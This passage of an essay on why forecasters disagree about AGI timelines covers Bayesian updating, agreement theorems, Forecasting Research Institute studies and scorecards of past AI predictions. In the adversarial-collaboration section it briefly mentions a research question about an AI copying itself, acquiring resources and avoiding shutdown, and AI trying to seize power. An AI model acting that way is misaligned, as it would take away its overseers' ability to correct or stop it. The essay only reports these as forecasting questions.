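| 3. Its successor plays some new video games decently | 70% | 50% | 15% | 55 | 13 |
| 4. Millions treat AI as a coworker, and AI researchers get twice as much done | 90% | 75% | 30% | 60 | 21 |
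| 5. AI does almost all of an AI company's research | 95% | 87% | 95% | 0 | 1 |

Up to stage 4, Kokotajlo and Erdil update much like A and B. Erdil's probability rises fivefold, yet the gap between his probability and Kokotajlo's still widens by 16 points, while the ratio of their odds fluctuates without much of a trend. They were drawing similar conclusions from each new event, so most of their disagreement existed before the story began.

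At stage 5, Erdil jumps from 30% to 95%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 44. For Kokotajlo and Cotra, the ratio at the same stage is about 2. Erdil had taken the description to mean that AI was doing nearly all the work of running an AI company, which he could hardly imagine without AGI. Another participant thought it meant only that AI was doing the technical research. Erdil said that on that reading he might move up slightly from 30%, or not at all. If he had stayed at 30%, his reading of one sentence would have made the gap 65 points instead of zero.

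### What a missing shopping assistant means

Forecasters can also agree on what happened but disagree about how likely it was under a given timeline. In the later comments under *AI Timelines*, Cotra said that AI had improved on long programming tasks about twice as fast as she had expected. But she had also expected an AI that could book flights and do her shopping by then, and there wasn't one she would use. She thought its absence was at least some evidence for later dates. The strength of that evidence depended on whether you had expected to see such assistants in 2024 if superintelligence was coming by 2027. She said many people held that expectation strongly, Kokotajlo hardly held it at all, and she was in between.

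Suppose two people both give superintelligence by 2027 a 50% chance, then both observe that there were no good assistants in 2024. One thinks this had a 10% chance of happening if superintelligence is that close and a 60% chance if it isn't, so that person's estimate falls to 14%. The other puts the two chances at 55% and 60%, so their estimate falls only to 48%, which is 34 points higher.

The three forecasters also disagreed about how to use the outside view. Cotra said Kokotajlo's timetable left little room for Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Erdil felt the same about Cotra's timetable. Kokotajlo replied that the law is just the planning fallacy, which affects people who imagine a series of steps but not people who extend a trend. For example, he said, nobody halves the slope of Moore's law to allow for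 it. He could easily picture AGI in 2025, and had already allowed for some delay by roughly doubling the wait, which gave him 2027.

Erdil had a more general doubt about arguments with wild conclusions. He said that you can tell a compelling story for or against such a conclusion, and that it is hard to judge how convincing either story should be. So an argument that changed Kokotajlo's forecast a lot would change Erdil's much less. Kokotajlo thought this kind of suspicion was a worse guide to the truth than building models and debating them. They can't easily settle this dispute by observing new AI systems, because they disagree about how much to trust arguments in general.

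### Shouldn't they agree eventually?

Two famous theorems seem to imply that rational people will end up agreeing. The statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved one of them in 1962. They showed that as two people watch the same endless stream of data, the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event in the stream shrinks to zero.

The main condition for their predictions to merge is that neither person rules out anything the other considers possible. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains that a weaker version holds when only one person meets this condition. If B allows for everything A considers possible, but not the reverse, A can be certain that their predictions will merge and B can't. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, describes the people in the theorem as rational and "not too opinionated".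 Someone who gives AGI a probability of exactly zero is too opinionated, because no likelihood ratio can raise that probability.

A and B meet the condition, but their probabilities would take a long time to converge. If the evidence keeps favouring early arrival at the same rate, it takes eight rounds to bring their probabilities for 2035 within one percentage point of each other. By then both are above 98%, and transformative AI may well have arrived, which would settle the disagreement.

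*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves a result that sounds even stronger and doesn't require endless data. If two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal, even if the two have seen different evidence. "Common knowledge" means that both know the two posteriors, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. If they trust each other, they can make their posteriors common knowledge by telling each other what they are.

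In Aumann's example, two people start out thinking that every possible bias of a coin is equally likely. Each tosses it once in private, and one gets heads while the other gets tails. By Laplace's rule, the first person gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads, and the second gives it 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

It is harder if they don't know how many times the other person tossed. Three heads in four tosses also gives 2/3, because (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 2/3, and one head in four gives 1/3. Each person may suspect that their own number is based on more tosses, and so move only part of the way toward the other's. The new numbers also carry information, so they can announce those, revise again and repeat. Aumann's result implies that they will keep revising until the numbers match.

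In the proof, the first person's announced probability is common knowledge, so they would have announced the same number after seeing anything consistent with the common knowledge. Averaging over all those possibilities therefore gives that number too, and this average is the probability of the event given only the common knowledge. The same is true of the second person. Because they share a prior, that probability is the same for both, so their announced numbers must be equal.

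Knowing each other's probabilities doesn't guarantee that two people will agree. Aumann describes a case in which one person says 1/2, the other says 1/3, and each knows the other's number. They can still disagree because the second person isn't sure that the first knows about the 1/3. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, finds that the proof of Aumann's theorem also relies on assumptions that its usual wording leaves out. For instance, the two must have common knowledge that they share a prior and that they both update on it correctly.

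Aumann knew that people who respect each other "disagree heartily" about probabilities. He thought this might count against the economist John Harsanyi's view that rational people with the same information must have the same probabilities. But he didn't consider it conclusive, because people may suspect each other of the systematic biases that Kahneman and Tversky had described. In 2023, Erdil expressed a similar doubt about his own reasoning, telling Cotra and Kokotajlo that he saw no reason to trust it as much as they seemed to trust theirs.

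A and B don't share a prior, so Aumann's theorem allows them to disagree openly and indefinitely. But their starting points are "priors" only relative to the evidence about AI. Both starting points came from reading the same economic history, and A and B could still argue about that history, for example about why growth stopped accelerating after 1880 and whether AI could make it accelerate again.

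### When more data doesn't help

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that agreement can also fail when people aren't sure what the evidence means. In the usual models, everyone knows how likely each observation is under each hypothesis. Without that knowledge, two people can watch the same data forever, predict the next observation equally well, and still disagree about which hypothesis is true.

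Suppose AI systems keep passing 90% of the tests that researchers devise for them. One forecaster thinks a 90% pass rate is five times as likely if AGI is near as if it is far off. Another suspects that the tests leave out whatever makes AGI hard, and thinks 90% is equally likely either way. After a thousand tests, both know the pass rate is about 90%, but the first multiplies the odds of AGI being near by five and the second leaves them unchanged. Another thousand tests wouldn't settle the disagreement, because they would only measure more exactly a pass rate the two already agree on.

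Evidence can even be so strong that people start to doubt it. Acemoglu and his co-authors give the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would be close to proof, but if the inspectors found it everywhere in the country, they would start to doubt their instruments. Similarly, someone might see an AI passing every test as a sign that the tests are too easy.

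Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a tiny doubt about what the evidence means can cause a large disagreement. For any of the usual models, some vanishingly small doubt leaves both people almost certain that they will end up far apart. Each is nearly sure of eventually learning the truth and nearly sure that the other won't. Whether this happens depends on how quickly a person's doubts fade for more extreme possibilities. If they fade as fast as the tails of a bell curve, agreement survives in the main case the three economists study, but if they fade much more slowly, it can break down. They also find that two people's views may come close together for a long time before drifting apart, so convergence doesn't guarantee lasting agreement.

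This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, which is about predicting more of the same data. Forecasters of AGI mostly look at test scores, revenue and time horizons. The theorem gives them grounds to expect agreement about next year's test scores, but not about whether an AI with those scores is close to doing everyone's job.

### Erdil's case in 2025

By early 2025 Erdil had moved his median for the automation of remote work from about 2063 to 2055. In Epoch AI's podcast *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, he debated his colleague Matthew Barnett and explained why he hadn't moved further. Barnett said the US economy would start growing by more than 5% a year in about 10 to 15 years, while Erdil said it would take 30 or more.

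AI's mathematical ability and AI companies' revenue had both grown about twice as fast as Erdil expected. But he saw no similar jump in what he called agency, the ability to make a sensible plan, notice when it fails and change it. One of his examples was a puzzle with 16 numbered files, one of which held a password. Under the rules, if a file was empty, so were all the files numbered below it. The password therefore had to be in the last file, but the models of the time opened files more or less at random. In another puzzle, with ten files, opening each file cost $1 and finding the password paid $3. A full search would lose money on average, so the sensible choice was not to search, but the models searched anyway.

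Barnett agreed that AI was bad at such things but thought there might be only one or two big obstacles left. Games, language and mathematics had each looked hard until AI suddenly got good at them, and agency could be next. Erdil answered that those successes had come during a decade in which the computation used for training grew about a billionfold. He expected it to grow perhaps another thousandfold by 2030, which at the same rate might be enough for one more success, and that one might not be agency. He also thought that each success tends to reveal an obstacle nobody had noticed.

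Barnett, then, treated progress in mathematics as evidence about agency, because both were examples of AI overcoming something hard, while Erdil treated it mostly as evidence about mathematics. More mathematical results, however impressive, would have changed Barnett's forecast more than Erdil's.

Barnett also asked why Erdil, who had already moved his forecast earlier several times, didn't move it further. Erdil said that before he studied AI closely, he might have put economic growth of 30% a year about 200 years away. Moving from 200 years to a few decades is a large update, and he thought the evidence didn't justify a larger one. This defence is reasonable as long as he can't already foresee the news that will next change his forecast.

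In the comments under the 2023 dialogue, Erdil similarly told Kokotajlo that progress in agency and in keeping track of long tasks was still roughly on trend. Kokotajlo replied that the trend itself was the problem, because the time horizon measured by METR was already about 40 minutes and was doubling every 200 days or so, which would bring it to a full day's work within four years. His concern was where the expected progress would lead, while Erdil had asked whether progress was faster than he expected.

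They had earlier tried to find an event that would tell their views apart. Kokotajlo, a philosopher who doesn't code, had many ideas for machine-learning experiments. He thought that within 4 years AI would probably be able to do the work of the engineers he needed, and Erdil thought it probably wouldn't within 15. They considered a deal in which Erdil would move toward Kokotajlo's position if AI could do this within 4 years, and Kokotajlo would move toward Erdil's if it couldn't. Such an event is much more useful than another test score, because they gave it very different probabilities and agreed in advance on what it would mean.

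### Dates that exaggerate or hide a disagreement

Erdil and Cotra partly agreed about AI in 2023, even though Erdil's median was 40 years and Cotra's was 13. Erdil gave a 50% chance that models like Davidson's, which forecast AI from the growth of computation, captured all or most of what mattered. He said he would agree with Cotra if they did, but otherwise he saw no other clear route to AGI and expected it to take much longer.

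Cotra's forecast gives a 50% chance of transformative AI within 13 years, so at half weight it contributes about 25 percentage points by then. Most of the other 25 points needed to reach the median have to come from the slower forecast, and that takes decades. Erdil gave a one-in-three chance that the wait would exceed 75 years and a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 175. Their medians were therefore 27 years apart mainly because Cotra trusted a type of model that Erdil only half trusted. Their probabilities of transformative AI within 13 years would have differed by a factor of roughly two.

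A much smaller difference can have a similar effect. Suppose two people agree that AI will arrive either by a fast route, in 2027–2030, or by a slow one, in 2041–2080, with each year within a range equally likely. One gives the fast route 55% and the other gives it 45%. The first person's median is 2030 and the second's is 2044, although evidence with a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5 would bring the second person to the first's probabilities.

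Two people can also disagree when their medians are close. After three rounds of evidence, A's and B's medians are just two years apart, but A still gives a 14% chance that transformative AI comes after 2060 or never, while B gives 2%. That difference could matter a lot to someone choosing a pension.

Comparing dates for different milestones causes further confusion. In April 2025, Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away* described Erdil and his business partner Tamay Besiroglu as expecting AGI in 2045 or later and doubting that an intelligence explosion was plausible. They were also convinced that the economy would one day double every year or two, or grow by 41% to 100% a year, although the title makes them sound like cautious economists. Erdil's view on whether explosive growth is possible is much closer to Kokotajlo's than to that of Jones, who called 30% growth very unlikely.

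### Kokotajlo and Erdil in November 2026

When Kokotajlo and Erdil met again in November 2026, their host, Patel, found that they agreed on much more than he had expected. Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, had moved his median for full automation to 2040. He gave around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%.

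In odds, 20% is 1 to 4 and 50% is 1 to 1, so they differ by a factor of at least four. A single round of evidence moves A's and B's odds by about as much. (In the conversation, Erdil gave a range of 10–20%, and at 10% the factor would be nine.) Cotra noticed the same difficulty in 2023, when she gave Kokotajlo's scenario 25% and he gave it 50%. She called the difference one bit of evidence, meaning a factor of two in probability. She said that people can easily come up with a reason worth one bit, but that they struggle to debate whether the reason deserves that much weight.

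We can't tell from these numbers how far the two men have converged. At the start of the 2023 story, their odds differed by a factor of 16. If Kokotajlo's "above 50%" means just over 50%, the factor is now about four, but if it means 80%, the factor is still 16. The earlier odds were also for AGI by 2027, while the current ones are for an intelligence explosion before 2029.

Erdil says he differs from Kokotajlo and Christiano mainly in how much they believe in the software-only singularity. A large jump requires the feedback between better AI and faster research to continue through many factors of ten before it stops, enough to fit something like ten years of progress into six months. He doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence in that. Kokotajlo thinks AI companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably speed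 up a lot. He expects AI's remaining weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, to disappear fairly quickly after that.

Strong evidence of progress can leave Kokotajlo and Erdil further apart. An intelligence explosion before 2029 requires that AI take over AI research soon and that the feedback be strong once it does. Suppose both men gave the first step a 75% chance. Kokotajlo's 50% forecast of an explosion would then imply a 67% chance of strong feedback, and Erdil's 20% would imply 27%. If AI does take over the research, Kokotajlo's forecast rises from 50% to 67% and Erdil's from 20% to 27%. Both have moved toward earlier dates, but the gap between them has grown from 30 points to 40.

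METR's findings at Anthropic are mostly evidence about the first step. Evidence about the second step would have to show whether progress keeps accelerating when the supply of computing power doesn't. That is hard to observe because companies keep buying more chips.

Evidence about how quickly AI learns new games may be easier to get. In 2023 Erdil said he would move substantially toward Kokotajlo's view if an AI trained on other kinds of video game became decent at a first-person shooter after about an hour of play. He now expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online games shop, by next year. Such an AI could meet his 2023 test, but only if it learns unfamiliar games quickly, without having trained on thousands of similar ones.

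Patel reports that neither man considers the remaining difference in probability huge. Both think that a 20% chance already calls for a serious plan, and that the world doesn't have one.

### Eight weeks of trying to agree

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, has tested whether a long and careful discussion can close a gap like this. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes an experiment from April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover for at least a million years. The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and two experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts recommended by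 staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by others in the effective altruism community.

For eight weeks, the skeptics and the concerned participants read, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics' median forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%.

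Even that movement owed little to the discussion. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and that three of them attributed this to politicians and the public paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the continued disagreement either, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

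The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair with one person from each side, they expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 points to 21.5, about 5%. They expected even less narrowing from near-term economic effects and most measures of AI's abilities, which dominate public arguments about AI.

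Part of the reason is that the study measured the gap in percentage points. Suppose both sides saw evidence that was ten times as likely if a catastrophe was coming. The skeptics would go from 0.12% to about 1.2%, and the concerned group would go from 20% to 71%. The gap would grow from 20 points to 70 even though both sides had given the evidence the same weight. A question can therefore be very informative without narrowing the gap between two people.

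But the concerned participants would have learned most from questions about whether researchers can make AI safe, while the skeptics' top questions were about lethal new technologies and AI that tries to seize power. Theoretical arguments generally didn't persuade the skeptics, but they said they would change their minds if someone demonstrated the dangers.

The skeptics and the concerned group both thought AI would probably beat people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% and 88%. They disagreed much more about when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, which the concerned group put at 2045 and the skeptics at 2450.

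Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of that difference to the groups' starting points. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group was thinking about what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. These are different reference classes, and neither group adopted the other's during eight weeks of discussion.

The study was small and was about catastrophe, not dates, so it is only indirect evidence about disagreements over timelines. An earlier, larger tournament by the same institute found a similar pattern. Experts and superforecasters often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years but still disagreed about the risk of extinction.

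For both groups, one of the most informative questions about 2030 was whether their own peers would have changed their minds by then. The researchers think this is probably because people expect their peers to do so only if something surprising has happened. It could also mean that some of them are waiting for each other to change their minds.

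## Which starting points have predicted better so far?

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI yet, but forecasters have also predicted when AI would reach certain test scores, revenue levels and other milestones, and many of those dates have passed. In recent years, most of these forecasts predicted slower progress than occurred. This seems to count against starting from base rates, though it is hard to tell whether base rates caused the errors.

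### Todd's scorecard

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI progress with forecasts by superforecasters, the general public, AI researchers, the heads of AI companies and himself. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI researchers did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were the only group whose forecasts were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. When they promised something within six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

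Several of the forecasts come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025. The institute surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Todd joined that August.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% at the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
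| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% at the end of 2026, well above the panel's average | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Most people: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most people: 4% | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
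| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054; Todd: 7% by the end of 2027 | Apparently September 2026 |

The researchers' date of 2054 is the median from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 people who had published at top AI conferences. It is their forecast for when AI would solve a problem such as one of the Millennium problems, seven maths problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, 21 months after the survey, and by October 2026 it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The panel's experts had been less pessimistic than the researchers in 2025, when the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040.

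Todd's own error on mathematics came from an inside-view argument about what would hold AI back, not from a base rate. He had expected that coming up with new ideas would be much harder for AI than solving difficult problems with known answers.

His forecasts for the tests were low for other reasons. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't realized that going from 2% to 4% on a test is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. He had treated it more like a step from 10% to 12%.

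Most forecasters, including Todd, did correctly expect that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

*AI 2027*, the best-known optimistic forecast, was too fast on most of its numbers. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and by July they had raised that to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

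Anthropic made a forecast in March 2025 that can soon be checked. It told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* explains why its author was skeptical. Todd's rule of thumb is to multiply the time a leader predicts something will take by one to three. Anthropic predicted about 21 months, so the rule gives a range from the end of 2026 to the middle of 2030, although Todd based it on promises with much shorter deadlines.

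### The 2022 tournament

Todd chose which forecasts to examine after he knew the outcomes, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute fixed its questions in advance. Its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, and the outcomes of 38 are now known.

Four of the 38 questions were about how well AI would do on particular tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what actually happened.

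| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on AI, but this may only reflect a tendency to expect fast progress in their own field. On climate technology, experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did, and their forecasts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million tonnes and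 experts 0.60 million.

Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. Taken individually, neither beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat extending the trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Still, both rules use only the past record, so the tournament is weak evidence against outside views in general and better evidence that superforecasters made poor use of the record on AI.

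The tournament also provides little evidence about whose long-range forecasts to believe, because participants who did well on the short-range questions were no more or less worried about the risks to humanity by 2100 than those who did badly.

### What the panel expects now

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful mental tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected this in 2050 if it happens at all. Superforecasters also gave 80%, but expected it in 2047.

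Those dates leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. To reach an overall chance of 50%, we need the year by which 62.5% of the successful cases have occurred, since 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. The experts put 50% of those cases before 2050 and 75% before 2065, so their overall median is roughly 2057. (Questions about what the panel will agree on are also easy to misread. The comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* record that the institute had to correct its account of an earlier one after a reader pointed out the mistake.)

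The superforecasters, who had underestimated AI most, have also revised their views most. In 2025 and again in 2026, the panel rated AI's likely effect by 2040 on a scale where electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which halved the gap. The public's average hardly changed. The institute also asked when AI would succeed at eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

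### Decades of failed predictions

People who distrust early dates often point out that experts have predicted human-level AI before. The organizers of the Dartmouth workshop thought a small group of scientists could make a significant advance in one summer. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that it was 15 to 25 years away. Experts contradicted one another, and their predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like past predictions that had already failed. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong) describes a later study of Dartmouth and four other well-known cases, which found that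 experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than expert judgment.

One of the 2012 findings, that experts were no different from non-experts, was a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced it to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

The record of early failures is also thinner than its reputation. Only six predictions in the cleaned-up data, AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, date from before 1980. Those six probably did give earlier dates than later predictions. But in the 1970s Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many computer scientists, and most of them thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. They were right. (The data also count against the suspicion that people put AI just inside their own lifetimes, since age and predicted waiting time are almost unrelated.)

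Public predictions give earlier dates than surveys of similar people. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests this is because optimists are more likely to become AI experts and optimistic predictions are more likely to get published. Both are reasons to expect a later date than one given in a newspaper interview, but they apply less to surveys.

Surveys also have a mixed record. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, from writing school essays to folding laundry. About six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that on the whole they had got the pace of progress "just right". The researchers who predicted that AI would solve a famous mathematical problem in 2054 did so two years after ChatGPT came out.

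In five years, the average predicted wait for AGI on Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about five, as the philosopher Toby Ord notes in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. If forecasters still always put AI 20 years away, the expected date would have receded by one year every year. Today's forecasts could still be wrong, but they don't resemble the predictions that Armstrong and Sotala collected.

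### Did the starting point matter?

The most direct test of starting points compares how well people who expect AGI early and people who expect it late predicted the same things. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* does this for 421 people who answered a survey about what AI would do in 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

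The forecasters' median predictions were good on most of the tests. They predicted 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. They were 20 points too low on a test of hacking skills and seven points too high on one of fixing software bugs. They were far too low on AI companies' revenue, predicting $16 billion a year when it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

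Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to predict higher test scores than those with later dates, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The later group's small lead could easily be due to chance. So a year of results, on questions chosen partly to test the worldview behind *AI 2027*, gave almost no evidence about which group's dates were better.

A forecaster can expect transformative AI to arrive late because they expect slow progress on tests, or because they expect fast progress on tests but don't think it means much. Erdil disagrees with Lifland largely for the second reason. Even perfect forecasts on every resolved question would not show which of them is right about the step from passing tests to doing everyone's job.

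The gap between AI's performance on tests and its effects in the world has led forecasters to err in both directions. An earlier analysis of a Metaculus tournament, on Open Philanthropy's website, found that forecasters had underestimated progress on tests but overestimated growth in computation and in the number of AI papers and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Since then, people have underestimated AI revenue several times over. But revenue in the tens of billions is still tiny next to the world economy and is a poor guide to whether economic growth could reach 30% a year.

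Politics has been harder to predict than technology. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that chatbots would write notes to themselves to reason better and then become agents, and he got the size of the largest training run of 2024 about right. He also predicted a surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided into ideological camps, but neither happened as he had expected. Similarly, in *AI 2027*, China brings its AI companies under central control by mid-2026, but the real companies still compete with one another. A good record on technology is a reason to trust someone's date for the Superhuman AI Researcher, provided no government steps in, but a weaker reason to trust their date for a transformed world, which depends on what governments and voters do.

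### Four wins or one?

The tournament's AI results look like four separate wins for the experts, who gave the outcomes 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying these figures would give a likelihood ratio of about 65 in favour of the experts' view of AI.

But the four outcomes were not independent, because language models improved faster than expected and this raised all four scores. Epoch AI notes that scores on different tests tend to rise together, perhaps because they all reflect the same underlying ability. If the four results amount to a single observation, the likelihood ratio is only about 3. The right figure is between 3 and 65, and probably closer to 3.

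The same caution applies to Todd's comparison, because most of his questions cover the same 18 months, in which the faster trend held. If progress had returned to the old trend, the forecasters who now look too slow would have looked sensible on nearly every question at once.

It is also unclear what the superforecasters did wrong. Some observers think most people in the 2022 tournament, including many of the experts, didn't know much about AI and took its recent progress for hype. Someone who hasn't looked at the data can miss a trend whether they prefer base rates or detailed models. The panel's 2026 answers somewhat support this explanation, because superforecasters who now follow AI every month give slightly earlier dates than the experts.

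### Which stretch of the trend?

The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon show how hard it is to credit one view over the other. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That is about 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or one doubling every seven months, almost exactly the historical rate of one every 210 days.

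Someone who used the recent doubling time of 3.6 months would have predicted about 7.6 hours, assuming the horizon grows equally fast at 80% and 50% success. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In October, Todd thought his six-hour forecast was on track.

Extrapolating from the long record gives 3.4 hours, and from the recent record, 7.6 hours. A forecaster could call either one an outside view. Forecasters usually choose between them based on an inside view, such as the belief that companies found a better way to train models in 2024 and have not yet exhausted its gains. The recent record has predicted better so far, but it won't always, because a lucky run is easier to mistake for a trend in a short stretch of data.

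Cotra's model was an inside view, and its largest error came from choosing a rate of algorithmic progress slower than the rate in the only study she had.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

If the scores don't show which starting point predicts better, perhaps nobody should choose one. In his essay for Forethought, Ord argues that most people should have "broad timelines", with probability spread over many years, rather than short or long ones. Well-informed people from different fields still disagree after looking at the evidence. Someone who holds a narrow range of dates must think it very unlikely that any of these others sees the matter more clearly, although an equal would do so about half the time.

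Ord adds that the experts' own forecasts cover a wider range of dates than their reputations suggest. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts was 2030, but he gave a 10% chance that it would come within about a year and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. Ord thinks a policymaker who understood this would conclude that Kokotajlo had no idea when it would happen, which he considers a better summary of the forecast than "four years".

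Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range of three to 100 years from now. He uses this forecast to defend slow projects. He puts the chance of transformative AI arriving within five years at about one in five, so a book that needs five years to have an effect loses only about a fifth of its expected value. He also wants governments to prepare for early arrival, as a mayor should if the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year.

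The strongest objection is that disagreement among experts depends on which evidence each has seen and how recently they looked. The panel's 2050 and the researchers' 2054 for mathematics also came from well-informed people, and anyone who gave the researchers' date equal weight with the others would have been badly wrong. New evidence can also deserve more weight than another opinion. Lifland and colleagues calculated that the AI-driven speed-up METR found at Anthropic was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although actual progress had been behind the scenario on most other measures.

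A rough calculation shows how much difference this objection makes. Ord gives a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years. Suppose he saw evidence four times as likely if that is true as if it is false. His one-in-five chance would rise to 50%, and his median would move from 2038 to about five years from now. That is a large change, and keeping the old date out of respect for the disagreement would be a mistake. But he would still give a 31% chance of arrival after 2038 and a 6% chance that it takes more than a century. To be 90% sure of arrival within five years, he would need evidence 36 times as likely, rather than four.
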